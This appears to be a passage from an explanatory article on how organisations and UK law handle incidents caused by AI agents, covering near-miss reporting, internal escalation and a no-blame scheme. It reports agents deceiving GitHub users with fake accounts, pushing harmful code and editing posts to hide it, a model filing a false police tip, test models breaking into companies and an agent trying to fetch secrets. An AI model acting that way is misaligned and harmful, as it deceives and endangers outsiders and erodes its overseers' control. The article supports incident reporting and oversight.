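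A separate British proposal, however, covers only attacks. The government plans to make medium-sized and large businesses report all cases of ransomware, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. This is partly to help the police and intelligence agencies track criminals, so it makes sense to leave out accidents, such as a business's own agent scrambling its files.

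### Should companies have to report near misses?

Miller's main complaint about the agent clause is that it does not cover near misses, such as the blocked attempt by an agent at his own firm, HelmGuard, to fetch secrets. He writes that under the Bill a company would report something like that voluntarily, if at all. He considers near misses an early warning, since the defences may be switched off when the next agent tries.

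He also objects to the wording, because "you can't lose oversight you never had". If nobody at a company knew an agent was running, the company could claim it had lost no oversight. The words "or control" may close this gap, but that depends on the regulations. Miller adds that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Ministers often promise letters when asked detailed questions, so this is weak evidence against the clause, though one would expect him to have an example ready.

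Miller is right that near misses contain useful information, although HelmGuard sells AI security and would benefit from a stricter rule. The government said much the same on 12 October, when it promised to look at how organisations could report near misses.

The government's case for a narrow scope dates from February, before the clause existed. MPs on the committee examining the Bill had proposed AI-specific reporting duties. The minister replied that the Bill did not single out any risk factor for reporting and that doing so would place "an undue priority on one category or source of risk" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). A hospital that can't treat patients has the same problem whether the cause is an agent, a flood or a criminal. The government has since accepted a clause about agents, which weakens the argument, but the argument is still a reason to limit the number of special rules.

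Reporting every blocked action would also be impractical. If a hospital's agents make 100,000 tool requests a week and its systems refuse 0.5% of them, the hospital would have 500 blocked actions to report each week. Nearly all of them would be trivial, such as an attempt to open a folder the agent had no permission to read. Staff would spend hours on the forms, and a regulator supervising several hundred hospitals would never read them.

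If companies had to report only blocked actions that could have stopped an essential service, they would avoid most of this paperwork. They would report an attempt to delete the live patient database but not the refused folder. Someone would still have to judge what could have happened, and companies would be tempted to judge in their own favor. Voluntary reports have a weakness too, because they are likely to come from companies that already watch their agents closely.

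Other critics think the government has taken too much power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the October amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and punish those that don't comply. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier, even if the developer was based abroad. Smith fears that this would delay access to new models, and cites research finding that developers had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. She also objects that the government tabled the clause so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it.

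Smith and Miller could both be right. A law can give ministers wide powers over AI developers and still leave ministers unaware that an agent nearly wiped a hospital's records. Leaving the definitions to regulations makes both problems harder to judge, because Parliament is voting on a clause before anyone has settled what it covers.

### When an agent harms outsiders

None of these rules fully covers an agent that affects someone with no connection to the organisation running it. Two organisations that test AI models had to deal with this situation in 2026.

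The first is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July, one of its agents began deceiving real people on GitHub during a test of hacking ability. It researched the maintainer of an open-source project, created fake accounts to make its proposal seem to have independent support, and sent messages meant to get people or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarised the institute's report on the incident, published on 4 August.

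The agent had been active for less than four days when the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff contained it within about an hour. The institute told GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub suspended the agent's account and helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users.

The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and turned off the model provider's safeguards against hacking to measure the agent's full ability. An office agent would rarely work under such conditions, so the case is poor evidence of what to expect from one, but it helps show what a warning should include. The agent had edited its earlier public posts to look harmless, so a user who checked the page afterwards might have seen nothing wrong. In a case like that, a useful warning includes the original text, so the agent's operator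 has to have kept a copy.

The second organisation is Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One model submitted a false tip to the police, and the company told them about it two months later. Until then, the police had no obvious way to tell that a machine had written the tip by accident. Somebody has to read a false tip even if nobody acts on it, and an unexplained one could point to an innocent person.

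Anthropic had faced a similar delay in the summer, over the break-ins at real companies during its security tests. It found these only after a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. Anthropic said none of them had detected the activity. In OpenAI's case, the AI platform Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

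An accident caused by somebody else's agent looks like an attack to the victim. A victim that notices the accident may call the police and start a full investigation of an intruder who doesn't exist. If the victim doesn't notice, only the agent's operator can warn it. Either way, the operator can save the victim a lot of trouble by getting in touch early.

The law puts less pressure on operators here than it does over personal data. The people the institute's agent contacted had no contract with the institute. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the most immediate legal problem in such cases may be a breach of the website's terms of use, and that American laws against unauthorised computer access may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A company's lawyers may therefore worry that a warning amounts to a confession. They should see the message before it goes out, but a company that withheld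 the information for two months would be in a much worse position if the outsider found out.

An office is more likely to face a more routine incident. Suppose an AI purchasing agent is told to check whether a supplier's order form works, and does so by submitting 200 orders. No personal data is involved and the company's own systems are fine, but the supplier will start filling the orders on Monday morning unless someone phones first.

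### Who should hear about it inside the company?

The first call should go to whoever can stop the agent, usually the duty responder. After that, the order depends mainly on which deadline runs out first:

- The agent's owner, who knows what it was supposed to do and what it is connected to.
- The person responsible for data protection, on the same day, if the agent may have deleted, changed or exposed personal data. They need most of the 72 hours to assess the risk.
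- The head of the department that has lost its files or its service.
- The legal department, if the incident may affect outsiders, customers' contracts or, at a listed company, investors.
- Colleagues who run agents with the same settings.
- The finance department, if the agent has spent money, so that it can dispute the bill.

This only works if the company has chosen these people beforehand. The NCSC advises organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In a small company, one person may have all five jobs. Legal 500 reports that the privacy regulator also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

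Senior managers also need to hear about serious cases, because they can't act on incidents that nobody reports to them. In guidance published on 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, said that senior managers and the firm remain responsible even if an outside provider supplies the agent. It expects firms to have suitable arrangements for escalating problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

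The employee who started the agent is often the only person who knows that something has gone wrong, particularly if the company never approved the agent. That employee can phone the security team immediately or try to fix the damage first and hope that nobody notices. If the last person who reported an agent got a formal warning, the employee will be tempted to keep quiet and may even ask the same agent to repair the damage.

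Even an hour's delay in reporting a loss can make the data harder to recover. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan about two hours after the deletion. Both owned the systems they had lost and had nobody to hide the loss from. An employee in their place might have waited until Monday, by which time a recycle bin could have emptied automatically or a temporary copy expired.

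American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can generally avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA, unless the violation was criminal. The authorities give up some punishments and learn about mistakes they would otherwise never hear of.

A company could similarly promise not to discipline staff for an honest mistake with an agent, even an unapproved one, if they report it promptly. The promise wouldn't cover an employee who used an agent to steal the client list, or one who deleted the logs after an incident. Some managers will think this is too lenient on careless people, and someone who turns off the approval prompts for the third time probably does need a firmer response. The company can deal with that after it has recovered its files.
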